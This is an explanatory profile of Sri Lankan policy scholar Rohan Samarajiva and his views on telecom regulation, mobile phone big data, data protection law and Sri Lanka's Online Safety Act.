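# Rohan Samarajiva on AI and Digital Policy in South Asia

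## Who is Rohan Samarajiva, and what did he learn from regulating telecoms?

Rohan Samarajiva, born in 1954, is a Sri Lankan scholar of communication policy. He is the founding chair of LIRNEasia, a think tank in Colombo that works on infrastructure and digital policy across developing Asia. He has written a great deal about phone networks, personal data and online content, and much less about artificial intelligence. Many of his arguments about what a small developing country's government can hope to regulate go back to 1998 and 1999, when he ran Sri Lanka's telecom regulator.

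He qualified as a lawyer in 1979 and then earned a doctorate at Simon Fraser University in Canada. According to his CV, LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva* (2018), he taught at Ohio State University from 1987 to 2000, a period that includes his time as Director General of Telecommunications, and then held a visiting chair at Delft in the Netherlands. From 2002 to 2004 he led infrastructure reform at Sri Lanka's economic reform ministry, where he helped design e-Sri Lanka, a government technology programme worth USD 83 million. He sat on the first board of the ICT Agency, the state's lead body for information technology, and returned to chair it in 2018–19. In a column listed on his author page, Views Bangladesh's *Rohan Samarajiva*, he wrote that over two decades of this effort to digitalise government had brought "meager returns".

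LIRNEasia opened in September 2004 with two full-time staff and Samarajiva as executive director. It grew out of LIRNE.NET, a network of European and African universities that he set up in 2000 with the telecom economists William Melody and Knud-Erik Skouby. About 15 people now work from the Colombo office and more than 30 researchers and consultants from elsewhere, according to LIRNEasia's *People Archive*. Helani Galpaya is the chief executive. The organisation surveys how poor people use phones, compares prices and regulators across countries, trains officials and advises governments. Its annual turnover is roughly USD 1 million, and its funders include the World Bank, the Ford Foundation and the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that also paid for the launch.

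### Running the regulator

A telecom regulator issues licences, which set out who may run a network and on what terms. It oversees interconnection, which lets customers of one company call customers of another. It also controls prices where competition does not keep them down, and allocates the radio spectrum that mobile phones use.

Until 1991 a single Sri Lankan government department made telecom policy, regulated the service and ran the phone network. By the time Samarajiva took office, the country had four mobile companies and two new fixed-line companies that connected homes by radio. They competed with Sri Lanka Telecom, the former monopoly. The Japanese operator NTT had bought 35% of Sri Lanka Telecom and taken over its management.

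In *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications* (2000), Samarajiva described the harsh terms the former monopoly had set for its mobile rivals. A mobile company paid the higher long-distance rate for every call it passed to the old network, a worse deal than ordinary customers got. It could connect at only one place and had to pay the whole cost of the connection. The former monopoly paid nothing for calls in the other direction. The regulator changed these terms in 1999.

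Samarajiva's agency also designed a subsidy for rural payphones, because Sri Lanka had 0.2 payphones per thousand people, compared with 1.57 in comparable countries. Any operator could claim about USD 750 for each new payphone, up to 25 in a district, and the scheme would end once each of the 25 districts had 100. Licence fees funded the scheme, which did not favour the old monopoly.

The interconnection case illustrates why he favours ex ante regulation, meaning rules set in advance for a sector rather than penalties imposed after harm occurs. A new phone company cannot refuse bad terms, because nearly everyone its customers want to call is on the monopoly's network. A competition court might eventually punish the monopoly, but by then the newcomer may have failed. He writes on his LIRNEasia author page, *Rohan Samarajiva*, that successful telecom reform "requires ex-ante, sector-specific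 regulation" under present conditions. He taught the same case on a course in Myanmar's capital in 2017. New Zealand's experience offers some outside support. It first relied on general competition law alone, but long disputes and uncertainty over interconnection prices led it to create sector regulators, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

Samarajiva prefers broad principles at the start, then mediation, and, if mediation fails, a decision in line with international practice. He objects to setting every rule before the first competitor arrives, roughly as Australia did with interconnection, because the old monopoly would then be the only company taking part when officials write the rules.

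That last step proved hard during his own term. The regulator ruled on fixed-line interconnection after a long attempt at mediation, and the former monopoly took the ruling to court. In several crises, the company, or people inside it, disrupted the physical connections between networks.

He concluded from this that competition does more for reform than the regulator can. His main evidence is that the old monopoly's own network grew 14.68% a year in 1992–95, before it faced direct rivals, and 31.97% a year in 1995–99. The rivals installed only 527 lines in 1996, yet the monopoly doubled its rate of new connections that year, so he credits the threat of competition more than the rivals' actual business. But in 1996 the government also turned the monopoly into a company and strengthened the regulator, and from August 1997 NTT ran the company. The 1996 jump is better evidence than the four-year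 average because it came before NTT took charge, but it covers only one year at one firm, and he had just left his post as regulator when he reported it.

He also wrote that new regulators tend to hire former staff of the monopoly, officials on loan or raw recruits, and to pay them badly. Such an agency cannot defend reform by itself, but competitors with money at stake will argue, complain and sue to defend it. He contrasted this with India, where the government broke up a professional and active regulator in early 2000, less than three years after its creation. He thought it had expertise and a statute behind it, but little public support and few strong competitors on its side. He therefore advised young agencies to take on popular causes early, such as rural service and billing complaints, to earn some standing before major disputes. Smith and Wellenius (1999) were thinking along similar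 lines in a World Bank note. They started from the premise that the goal is a well-performing sector, whether or not the agency is a success, and looked for ways to reduce the number of decisions a weak agency has to make.

### The question Nokia brought

In 2008 Nokia, then a leading supplier of phones and network equipment, asked LIRNEasia why countries in South Asia had the lowest mobile prices in the world despite having no great reputation for regulation. The usual view, Samarajiva recalled in a post for LIRNEasia (2022), was that good results needed stable policy and an independent, efficient regulator.

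Nokia measured the monthly cost of owning a phone as the total of its cheapest handset spread over time, a light prepaid package of 30 calls and 33 texts, and taxes. In 2007, the average across 77 emerging economies was about USD 13. Only Sri Lanka, India, Bangladesh and Pakistan were below USD 5, according to slides from Nokia Siemens Networks (2011). *Price of mobile services here low but perceptions high* (The Sunday Times, 2008) reported LIRNEasia's own price comparison, which excluded the handset. LIRNEasia had also surveyed 10,000 people in six countries about phone use among the poor, and Samarajiva presented the results in *How the developing world may participate in the global Internet Economy* (2009).

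| Country | Light prepaid use, USD a month | Poor people who had used a phone in the past three months | Poor phone users who used the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 2.46 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Pakistan | 3.34 | 96% | 2.2% |
| India | 3.72 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | 3.83 | 88% | 3.2% |
| Philippines | – | 79% | 20.7% |
| Thailand | – | 77% | 23.0% |

Many people used a phone without owning one, by borrowing someone else's or paying to make calls on it. About 80% of non-owners could reach a phone within five minutes.

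LIRNEasia considered obvious explanations such as income per head, population density and quality of governance, but rejected each one because some other country did better on it and still had higher phone prices. It instead credited a business model that it named the "budget telecom network model", after budget airlines. One operator in each country went after poor customers, and its competitors soon copied it. Prepaid cards eliminated billing and bad debts, and let people buy a little service when they had a little money. Operators cut their running costs and tried to fill the network with paid minutes, whereas companies in rich countries focused on the average bill per customer. A network costs about the same to run whether it is busy or idle, so many tiny payments could cover its costs.

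Samarajiva listed the model's drawbacks as patchy service for customers and volatile returns for companies. The model also needed competition. Nepal resembled its neighbours but had high prices until 2009, when companies with fixed-line licences entered the mobile market indirectly and prices fell. Nepal is the closest thing here to a test, but it is only one case. The four countries with low prices shared the business model, which does not prove that the model lowered their prices, although its later spread fits that explanation. A year after the first study, the average cost had fallen to USD 10.88 and twelve countries were under USD 5.

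The price advantage lasted. The World Bank's *If you want to make a mobile phone call* (2016) reports that six of the ten cheapest countries for mobile use in 2014 were in South Asia, though people in developed countries still paid less as a share of their income.

In 2009, Samarajiva told a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum that when a business model is working, policy should follow from what the model needs and "less from public administration theory" (LIRNEasia, *Rohan Samarajiva speaks at OECD/infoDev workshop at the Internet Governance Forum*, 2009). Regulators would still have a role, because his list of needs began with market entry and spectrum, which only the state can grant. The list also included action against the price squeeze, where the owner of a network charges rivals so much for access that they cannot match its retail price. But he had no sympathy for established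 operators in Africa who, once the model reached them, asked their regulators to protect them from price competition.

He wanted lighter control of prices and service quality, and an end to the levies that fund rural service. As a regulator, however, he had made the phone company compensate customers for late connections and had used licence fees to pay for rural payphones. His position most likely changed because the market had moved from one dominant fixed network to several mobile companies competing for the same customers.

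So a weak state can achieve a lot by letting enough companies into the market. The government only has to do this once, and it is hard to undo because the companies will resist. Daily supervision is much harder for such a state. The last column of the table shows the limits of this approach. Cheap calls had not brought the South Asian poor online, and Samarajiva blamed the cost of international links above all. His remedy included wholesale access to high-capacity lines, which again requires a regulator.

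### Which lessons travel?

On the same author page where he calls for ex ante regulation, Samarajiva writes that the theories and concepts behind regulatory agencies are "not nation-specific". He also doubts that poor countries should copy rich countries' laws, and his usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In the 2009 talk, he endorsed the 1994 argument by the economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller that regulatory solutions must fit a country's institutions.

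These positions are compatible. A company that owns the main network can shut out its rivals in any country, so the reasons for regulating it apply everywhere. Whether a particular agency can stop it depends on local pay scales, courts and ministers. For example, Sri Lanka's 1991 telecom law followed the model of Britain's regulator, OFTEL, and put one official in charge. But it also made the office a government department, which could not afford qualified staff, and most licence conditions went unenforced until Parliament replaced the office with a commission in 1996. Locally drafted laws can fail too. After years of consultation, Sri Lanka passed an electricity law in 2002 that would have rewarded efficiency, but nobody implemented it, and a new government later removed its key parts.

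It is hard to know in advance which imported rules will work in a new country. In 2000, Samarajiva was happy to impose international practice on companies that could not agree about interconnection. He has doubts about other imported rules, and the difference may be who will press for enforcement, though this is an inference from his work. Rival companies have lawyers and a motive to get an interconnection rule enforced, while some other laws rely on an understaffed agency to find and prove every breach without such help.

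### Judging the regulator now

In May 2024 Samarajiva wrote about a government bill to amend the telecom law. The bill gave the regulator new powers to analyse markets, prevent companies from gaining significant market power and promote fair competition. These are close to the ex ante powers he had long argued for. Yet his Daily FT analysis, *Telecom Act amendments don't address the future* (2024), called for the government to withdraw the bill and consult the public.

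He objected to the body that would hold the powers. Its chair is automatically the top civil servant of whichever ministry the president puts in charge. Under President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, that was a retired general at the Ministry of Defence. The minister can dismiss the director general without giving a reason. The government had agreed to outside approval for members of its new Online Safety Commission, which Samarajiva considered less powerful, but did not change appointments to the telecom regulator. He doubted that the Supreme Court would let such a political body order companies to undo a merger.

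As director general, he had tried to arrange for staff to move between regulatory agencies, but failed. The state's salaries commission had also rejected a proposal for higher pay, so his agency offered private health cover to compensate. About 25 years later, he found the same problem with pay at an agency that had brought in an average of Rs. 15.5 billion a year over the past decade. Recent laws for the central bank and the anti-corruption commission allow proper salaries, but this bill did not.

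He also thought the drafters had missed some policy choices. In 2003 Sri Lanka's regulator had tried to make operators share the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Hong Kong instead offered cheap land so that companies would build more stations. Samarajiva asked whether anyone had considered both approaches, without favoring either.

The government did not withdraw the bill. Several petitioners challenged it in the Supreme Court, officials agreed to make the changes the court required, and Parliament passed it without a vote on 9 July 2024. During the debate, opposition MP Charitha Herath said that the court had agreed with Samarajiva's opinions, according to LIRNEasia's *TelecomLaw Archives*. Herath, who also called Samarajiva "my friend", was not a neutral judge of his influence.

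A year later the issue was Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. The regulator had licensed it in 2024, but a new government delayed the launch until it could be sure of lawful interception, the recording of particular communications for the police or security agencies. In *Starlink and lawful interception*, published in June 2025, Samarajiva argued that a licence binds both sides and that a government scares off investors if it changes one without following proper procedure. He said the regulator should have put the licence on its website. Because it had not, he could not check whether the licence covered interception. Other licences were inconsistent on this point, since Sri Lanka Telecom's had an interception condition and the mobile operator Mobitel's did not, though both dated from 2023.

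Starlink's gateway, the ground station that connects the satellites to the rest of the internet, was outside Sri Lanka and probably handled traffic from several countries together. India could demand a gateway on its own soil because Starlink wanted the Indian market, but Sri Lanka had little to bargain with. Samarajiva recommended "quiet negotiation" and warned that the dispute might end with Starlink leaving, or with the Trump administration treating Sri Lanka as hostile to an American company.

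Samarajiva had warned about a withdrawal, but Starlink stayed and opened its service on 2 July 2025, a month after his article. Daily Mirror's *Starlink internet service to launch for local customers after one-week inspection* reported that the company and the regulator held several rounds of talks about the data the regulator needed for security purposes. The government reached this outcome by negotiating, as he had advised.

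## How does he think personal data should be used and protected?

The Starlink dispute was about how much the state may learn from people's communications. Since 1991, Samarajiva has worked on the wider question of who may use the records that companies build up while serving their customers. As a researcher, he wants to use such records for public purposes, and he is sceptical of the usual laws for protecting them.

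### What phone records can show

LIRNEasia began studying mobile network data in 2012. Samarajiva and Sriganesh Lokanathan, who co-founded its big data team, negotiated access to the records, according to Daily FT's *Sri Lankan expert at forefront of big data for development*. The operators that agreed had about 10 million subscribers, more than half the population according to Lokanathan (2013) in *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Development in Sri Lanka*.

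A phone creates a call record whenever its owner makes or receives a call, sends a text or goes online. The record contains both phone numbers, the time, the length of the call and the base station that handled it, but not the conversation. Operators keep these records for billing. In *Big Data to Improve Urban Planning* (2015), Samarajiva, Lokanathan and colleagues explained how they obtained them. The operators pseudonymised the records on their own premises by replacing phone numbers with codes, and kept the key. The researchers could see that one code had called another, but not who either person was. LIRNEasia signed non-disclosure agreements with substantial financial penalties, and its researchers saw only the data they needed.

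To find out who commutes into Colombo, the team treated the area where each phone appeared most often between 9 pm and 5 am as its owner's home, and the area where it appeared most often between 10 am and 3 pm as the workplace. People use their phones only now and then, so the team combined several months of records. Of the city's daytime population, 47% commuted in, more than half of them from ten neighbouring areas. In 2011 the urban development ministry had proposed a single city corporation for Colombo and some suburbs, with about 1 million people. The commuting pattern supported a larger one of about 2 million. The team also used the records to identify where crowds gathered during the day, and the results closely matched a conventional transport survey that had cost more than USD 300,000.

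The same data showed how people used land. A base station in a business district is busiest around midday and quiet at weekends, while one in a residential area peaks at about 7 pm every day. An algorithm used these daily patterns to classify the areas around base stations in Colombo District as commercial, residential or mixed. The resulting map showed commercial activity far beyond the zones in the city's master plans. It could not show what kind of business occupied a place, so planners would still have to visit.

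Disease forecasting was a harder test of the value of phone data. Dengue mosquitoes travel less than a kilometre, so the virus reaches new areas mostly through infected people. In a project Samarajiva led, researchers combined weekly dengue cases from 2013 and 2014 with weather data and estimates of people's movements from call records. LIRNEasia's *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Developmental Policy* (2017) reports that movement data improved every model the team tested it in. The model with the smallest errors improved modestly, with its average error falling by about 3.5% and the share of variation it explained rising from 35% to 40%. A later version covering 20 health divisions explained 93%, but the report gives no comparable figure without phone data, so it is unclear how much that data contributed. The health ministry's figures also recorded where patients were treated, which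 may be far from where they were infected.

LIRNEasia says that planners of the Western Region Megapolis, a government scheme for greater Colombo, used some of this research. Part of the research soon became redundant because Facebook released free, more detailed population maps of Sri Lanka.

### Privacy, marginalisation and competition

Samarajiva (2017), in *Big data for development for the Global South*, examined three harms that big data research can cause or make worse. He thought most of the debate was about privacy and too little about marginalisation, by which he meant that people who leave few digital traces are left out of the evidence behind public decisions. His example was Street Bump, a City of Boston app that used the motion sensors of smartphones in cars to find potholes. In a city where only the rich have cars and smartphones, the app would send repair crews to rich neighbourhoods.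 LIRNEasia preferred call records because even the cheapest handset creates them, though they still omit people without phones.

This concern sets him apart from strict defenders of privacy. Someone who appears in no dataset has excellent privacy, but a government can't direct help to poor households it doesn't know about. He acknowledges the opposite view, which he associates with the political scientist James Scott, that people are safer when the state knows too little about them to manipulate them. Samarajiva's answer depends on public policy being well intentioned, at least most of the time.

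Samarajiva's approach to privacy follows that of the American legal scholar Daniel Solove. Solove thought the concept too vague to define and instead listed sixteen specific problems, such as surveillance, insecurity and disclosure. Samarajiva judged nine of them relevant to phone records. Most of the nine harm an individual only if somebody can connect a record to that person, so he focuses mainly on preventing identification.

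He is wary of extending privacy rights to groups. Governments routinely target policies by age, sex or district, and he thinks a modern state could not function otherwise. Yet his own team's work shows why other scholars want some protection for groups. Samarajiva and colleagues used calling patterns alone to divide Sri Lanka into eleven communities, and found that the Eastern Province split into two. They found this intriguing given the Tamil Tigers' claim to an ethnic homeland in the north and east. Such a finding could affect a whole ethnic group even though it identifies no individual.

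Damage to competition is closer to his work as a regulator. A company with a lot of customer data can use it to win in neighbouring markets. The French competition authority ruled in 2014 that the energy company GDF Suez had unfairly used data from its regulated monopoly in this way. Samarajiva argues that strict privacy rules can strengthen such companies, because the rules stop them from sharing data with outsiders but not from using it themselves.

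He also drafted guidelines for phone companies that share records. In August 2014 LIRNEasia discussed them in Negombo with all of Sri Lanka's mobile operators and with industry representatives from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, according to LIRNEasia's *draft guidelines Archives*. In *Draft Code of Conduct for Third-Party Use of Big Data*, Samarajiva (2014) hoped that the guidelines would lead to a voluntary code and make each release of data cheaper to arrange. Operators would promise not to track customers actively, "except as required by applicable law", and to collect no more data than the network needs. Their contracts with whoever received the records would include other rules.

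| Risk | Draft rule | Contracts for identifiable records | Contracts for anonymised records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone works out who is in the data | Make best efforts to prevent it | No | Yes |
| Misuse of people's identities | Release only for stated purposes, after an ethics review | Yes | No |
| Leaks and theft | The recipient takes on the duty to keep the data secure | Yes | No |
| Wider access to the data | Include terms that reduce the risk | Yes | Yes |
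| Unfair competition | Treat similar outsiders equally, unless they compete with the operator | Yes | Yes |

Samarajiva's slides in LIRNEasia's *Public-interest uses of Big Data* (2015) list marginalisation as a harm that the draft guidelines did not yet address.

### Why he doubts consent

Most data protection laws rely on informed consent and purpose limits. A company tells people what it will do with their data, they agree, and it does nothing else with it. Samarajiva argues that this approach dates from the 1970s, when people gave information by filling in forms. But the customer and the network produce a call record together, as a by-product of the call. The phone company needs the record to send a bill and to see which base stations are overloaded. When a customer signs up, nobody knows that the records might later help forecast dengue, so the company can't ask permission for that use.

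He expects lawyers to get around this by writing a consent form that covers everything the company might want to do. Customers will sign it because they need a phone. But the form will not cover researchers or start-ups whose ideas came later, so the rule shuts them out and barely restrains the company. He sees merit in a proposal by Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, to allow the collection of data that useful services generate anyway and to regulate what happens to the data afterwards. He also thinks notifying everyone whose phone passes a base station and letting them correct the record would be impossibly expensive, although he accepts the case for such rights with credit reports.

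In 2017, Carnegie India, a New Delhi think tank, held a roundtable with him. Participants took a more traditional view, arguing that organisations should use personal data only for specified purposes and under a detailed agreement with the individual, according to the think tank's *Big Data, Development, and Governance* (2017).

Consent matters more if pseudonyms are easy to break. According to *Ethical Privacy Guidelines for Mobile*, it can be very difficult to predict whether someone will re-identify supposedly anonymous records, and those who might obtain them include identity thieves, abusive spouses and authoritarian governments. In the Colombo study, the team could work out a home area and a work area for each code, which gives some idea of the risk. Someone who had the records and knew where a neighbour lived and worked, and perhaps one or two of the neighbour's trips, could rule out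 most of the other codes.

Samarajiva agrees that this is the main danger to individuals when researchers combine data. His draft guidelines address it with a promise of best efforts and with working groups to follow the latest techniques. LIRNEasia's penalties and access controls were stricter. But it had dealt with the operators for more than a decade, and the team doubted that other organisations would get the same access. Its experience is a much better reason to trust a careful research institute with such records than to trust every firm that might want them.

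State access is harder to deal with, because a government can order an operator to hand over data. Samarajiva and Perera-Gomez (2018), in *Bulk Data*, recalled that protesters in Kyiv received texts in January 2014 telling them they were on record as participants in a mass riot. Samarajiva and Perera-Gomez still defended the use of bulk phone records after a crime, which they compared to investigating everyone who was at the scene. They rejected limiting police to people already under suspicion, arguing that criminals would take care to avoid suspicion.

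They proposed several safeguards. A court or another independent authority would approve each request, and companies could publish broad outlines of what governments asked for. Police would keep the data separate and restrict access to it, a proposal that drew on a Nepal Supreme Court ruling that it was illegal to retain phone data from a murder investigation and use it for other purposes. They did not settle how long police may keep data or what should happen when the law itself is unjust. The safeguards depend on judges who are willing to refuse government requests. The draft guidelines also make an exception for surveillance required by law, so the protection they offer depends on what that law allows.

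### Should poorer countries copy the GDPR?

In September 2022, Samarajiva gave a keynote at the University of Sydney about states and global technology companies. In the abstract, published in LIRNEasia's *Talk on the asymmetric relationships between nation states & global tech companies* (2022), he wrote that the GDPR "is not fully enforceable even in Europe" and asked whether it should be the model for the Global South. He also asked whether countries there can regulate global technology companies effectively, whether they should try, and why it is important to separate data localisation from data protection. He did not answer these questions in the abstract, though the wording of the last one implies that he thinks the separation matters.

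Data protection and data localisation are easy to confuse because the same law often covers both. Data protection limits what anyone may do with personal data, wherever they keep it. Data localisation requires them to keep it inside the country. That does not make the data safe, because a badly run server in Colombo can leak as easily as one abroad.

Sri Lanka had already adopted much of the European approach by then. Its Data Protection Act became law on 19 March 2022 and was South Asia's first comprehensive data privacy law, according to Greenleaf's *Sri Lanka’s Act is finalised with a stronger DPA*. It applies to government bodies, banks, phone companies, hospitals and other organisations that process personal data, according to ICTA's *Personal Data Protection Act No* (2022). People can ask to see, correct or erase their data, and to have decisions that a computer made alone reviewed.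 A new Data Protection Authority was to hear their appeals.

Three days later, the Colombo newspaper Daily FT published an analysis, *Personal Data Protection Act passed* (2022), which LIRNEasia reposted. Its author is unconfirmed, so it is better evidence of the arguments LIRNEasia wanted to promote than of Samarajiva's own opinion of the Act. But its passage on consent is very close to his 2017 paper.

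The article objected mainly to the cost of complying. It argued that a one-person business that delivers gas cylinders and keeps a list of customers could hardly appoint a qualified data protection officer, so small firms would ignore the law and the authority would let them. Restricting data to the purpose it was collected for might also hold back machine learning, which needs large amounts of data that people supplied for other reasons. The article praised the drafters for dropping a requirement that every organisation register with the authority, noting that global internet companies had ignored Nepal's attempt to make them register.

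It also estimated that an efficient authority would need about USD 10 million a year, far more than the Treasury was likely to provide. One of its benchmarks was California's new privacy agency. California's wages are many times higher than Sri Lanka's and its population is nearly twice as large, so the real cost may be much lower.

The article objected that the Act's data localisation rules would confine public bodies to a few local data centres. It argued that these centres offered worse value than global cloud services and would have less reason to improve without competition from them. Late changes to the bill gave private companies more freedom. SriLankan Airlines, for example, could stay in an international frequent-flyer programme that processes data abroad.

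### Postponed, then amended

The authority was due to start enforcing the Act on 18 March 2025, but the government cancelled that date four days beforehand. The Ministry of Digital Economy's *Cabinet nod for Personal Data Protection Amendment Bill* (2025) explained that the Act would bind every level of government down to village officers, and that the state needed more trained people and technical capacity to comply. Many organisations had also asked for more time. The ministry wanted to amend the Act first, partly to give public bodies more choice of technology, including AI systems.

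The 2022 article had warned about this lack of capacity. The delay does not show that a simpler law would have worked better, because Sri Lanka has not tried one. The Act also had some effect before anyone could enforce it. The technology lawyer Thanuki Goonesinghe said that companies had been following the authority's draft directives and had begun to build privacy into their internal processes (Rajawasam, 2025, *PDPA amendment bill may upend DPA directives progress*). Goonesinghe worried that the amendment would undo this work. If this account is right, a European-style law can change how larger companies behave even when the regulator is weak, and imperfect enforcement is not enough reason to reject it.

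In May 2025 more than 30 civil society groups that wanted a stronger law asked the president to withdraw the amendment bill, in a letter Daily FT published as *Withdraw DPA (amendment) Bill placed on Gazette in March* (2025). They argued that citizens do not know how organisations use their data and have little power against them, so they need clear rights and remedies that work in practice. They wanted the Constitutional Council to approve appointments to the authority, because the president alone chose its leaders. They also asked for an exemption for journalists. They worried about vague exceptions for national security because laws of that kind had hurt minorities most in the past. Their concerns directly challenge Samarajiva's assumption that a state that knows its citizens well will mostly use the knowledge to help them.

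The letter appealed to international standards without naming the GDPR. It endorsed ten principles from a UN expert on privacy, including consent and purpose, the two that Samarajiva doubts are suited to by-product data. The groups and the 2022 article both predicted that an underfunded authority would fail. The groups therefore called for making it independent and checking that public bodies were ready, while the article called for a less demanding law.

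Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* (2025), which became law on 30 October 2025, largely removes the localisation rule that the 2022 article criticised. Public bodies may now send personal data abroad on the same terms as companies, except for categories that the minister lists. Any organisation that sends personal data abroad must obtain binding commitments from the recipient unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An outside contractor can now serve as a data protection officer, which may reduce costs for smaller organisations. The amendment does not give the Constitutional Council a role in appointments or add an exemption for journalists.

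It also removed the deadline for bringing the Act into force. The original law allowed at most 36 months, but the duties now begin on whatever dates the minister publishes in the official gazette. In its undated guide *Data Protection in Sri Lanka*, the law firm DLA Piper treats the Act as not yet operational. The authority does not investigate complaints or hear appeals before the start date, so whether people can use their new rights in late 2026 depends on the minister's order.

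## Can a small country make global social media companies remove harmful content?

Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act, like its Data Protection Act, was slow to take full effect. It became law on 1 February 2024, but by October 2025 nobody had appointed the commission meant to run it. Samarajiva thinks the law can't protect people from harmful posts, although the government said it would. He thinks a country of about 22 million people will get more from the platforms by cooperating with them than by threatening them. In his 2022 Sydney keynote, he had asked whether such countries can regulate global technology companies at all.

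### How the Act works

Section 12 makes it a crime for anyone, in Sri Lanka or abroad, to threaten national security, public health or public order by communicating a false statement. It also covers false statements that promote "feelings of ill-will and hostility between different classes of people". The maximum penalty is five years in prison plus a fine of Rs. 500,000. Other sections deal with harassment, online fraud, child abuse and bots.

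Someone who wants a post removed has two routes, which Samarajiva (2023) described in *Implications of “Online Safety” Bill* before the bill became law. Parliament later amended the bill, so some details may have changed.

Under what is now section 23, a person aggrieved by a post can complain to the five-member commission. If the commission thinks there is enough material, its officers investigate, and it can then tell whoever posted the statement to stop it circulating within 24 hours. If that person does nothing, the commission tells the platform or internet provider to remove or block the post within another 24 hours. Anyone who disobeys a directive to stop communicating a statement faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to Rs. 1 million. The court decides only whether they obeyed, not whether the commission was right about the statement.

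Under section 24, the complainant goes to a magistrate instead. The magistrate can make a conditional order against the person who posted the statement, or against the platform or provider. If the person does not appear within seven days, the order becomes final. Otherwise the magistrate should finish the hearing within two weeks.

Public Security Minister Tiran Alles told Parliament that the bill was mainly meant to prevent the abuse of women and children online, according to the Sunday Times' *Online safety bill hacked*. There had been more than 8,000 complaints of online crime the year before. Reuters' *Sri Lanka parliament passes bill to regulate online content* (2024) reported that the government also wanted to deal with fraud and with false statements that affect national security, while opposition politicians and activists expected the law to muzzle free speech.

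Forty-five petitioners challenged the bill. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could pass it by a simple majority if it amended 31 provisions, according to LIRNEasia's *online safety bill Archives*. Parliament passed the bill on 24 January 2024, after a vote of 108 to 62 at the second reading, according to the Parliament of Sri Lanka. Opposition MPs said the government's amendments did not match the court's ruling. The government's lawyers denied this. The dispute mattered because Sri Lankan courts cannot strike down an Act once Parliament has passed it.

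### Vague offences and slow orders

In his 2023 slides, Samarajiva used the harassment offence in the Sri Lankan bill, now section 20, to show the bill's loose drafting. California's law on "revenge porn" covers intimate images meant to stay private, and Britain's covers private sexual photographs and films. The Sri Lankan bill covered any information a person might reasonably expect to remain private, and its definition of harassment included causing distress. It could therefore cover a post about a politician's love affair as well as a stolen nude photograph.

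Samarajiva offered two possible explanations for the vague drafting, without choosing between them. If the government wanted harmful posts removed quickly, it had misunderstood the problem, perhaps because it consulted too little or assumed that the solution had to be a law. If it wanted people to censor themselves, vagueness would help, because users and companies who can't tell what is illegal will avoid anything risky. This would reduce ordinary political argument as well as harmful posts.

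There is a little evidence of self-censorship. The Global Network Initiative's *Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act* describes a meeting with Tamil activists from the north and east a week or two after the Act passed, when the law was already having a chilling effect on what they posted about war crimes and enforced disappearances. One meeting can't show how common this was, but it suggests that a law can discourage speech before anyone enforces it.

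Samarajiva had become more suspicious of the government's motives by the time he and Sachini Ranasinghe, a lawyer and researcher at LIRNEasia, wrote *What to do about Online Safety Act?* (2025). They called for Parliament to delete section 12 because its terms were "irremediably vague", and noted that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated vagueness as a breach of the constitution. The argument is weaker than it looks, since the same court had reviewed the bill and let it go ahead with changes.

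In LIRNEasia's *Suggested Amendments to the Online Safety Act No 09 of 2024* (2025), their colleague Ashwini Natesan also criticised the wording of section 12, but would keep the offence and define "false statement" precisely. Natesan would also keep the commission and give the Constitutional Council a stronger say in choosing its members, while Samarajiva and Ranasinghe would abolish the commission. They could accept trained judges interpreting vague language, but not five people outside the courts deciding what is true and what promotes hostility.

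Better drafting would not solve the problem of speed. Samarajiva also drafted the comments that LIRNEasia (2025) sent to the Ministry of Justice that September, which criticised the Act's drafters for failing to understand how content goes viral. A post can reach most of its audience within hours. Under the bill's timetable, it could stay online for two days after the commission finished investigating, because the person who posted it and the platform would each have 24 hours to act. A hearing before a magistrate could take two weeks, and by then many people may have copied the post.

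### Would the platforms leave?

During the debate over the bill, LIRNEasia published a warning that platforms would probably withdraw if obeying a regulator in "a small and insignificant market" cost them too much. The warning's author is unconfirmed and may not be Samarajiva. In a 2025 article, he and Ranasinghe make the milder claim that orders from a commission would lead companies to "run everything through their lawyers", which would slow removals down.

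The Asia Internet Coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and X, called the bill "unworkable" and said it would reduce foreign investment, according to The News' *Sri Lanka passes tough social media law*. Companies have an obvious interest in making such a law look dangerous. Sri Lanka has not properly tested the prediction because it has had no commission to issue orders. In November 2025, Meta still had a head of public policy for the country, who spoke at a conference in Colombo that month.

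Other countries' experience is mixed. Facebook obeyed orders under Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods, even though the country has only about 6 million people. In 2020 the company objected to an order to block a page there, but complied. Singapore is rich, however, and hosts many technology companies' regional offices. In Canada, Meta removed news from its platforms in 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law, but otherwise kept operating. A similar partial withdrawal seems more likely in Sri Lanka than a complete one. A company could drop one service, or ignore the orders and see whether the government would block it.

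### What six cases can show

Without a commission, people could use only the magistrate route. Samarajiva and Ranasinghe counted six cases by October 2025. No woman had brought any of them, and all but one of the complainants were engaged in politics, including an opposition front-bencher. One case had been dismissed on preliminary objections, and the other five were unfinished. The first concerned a presidential candidate's troubles with a lover, and Samarajiva and Ranasinghe argue that the case only made more people aware of the story.

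They concluded that the Act is "by, and for, the political class". In their view, it gives politicians a substitute for criminal defamation, which Sri Lanka had abolished. They admitted that they too had once read section 20 as protection for women. An incident from July 2024 fits their account. The MP Kavinda Jayawardena tried to complain to the police about a defamatory Facebook post, then apologised to Parliament for having opposed the bill, according to Newsfirst's *Kavinda Apologizes For Voting Against OSB* (2024). An official had explained that the commission did not exist yet.

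Six cases are not enough to establish whom the law serves. If men and women were equally likely to file, and each filed independently, the chance that all six complainants would be men is 1 in 64. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this pattern could have arisen even if politicians didn't design the law for themselves. Politicians can afford lawyers and know how to use a new law. A woman whose intimate photographs are circulating may not want a court case that draws attention to them. The cases also can't show how a commission would have behaved.

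The unfinished cases are better evidence that the courts are slow. They don't necessarily mean the posts are still online, because a magistrate can issue a conditional order at the start of a case. Judging the Act as a takedown law would require knowing how many of these orders magistrates issued and how quickly platforms obeyed them.

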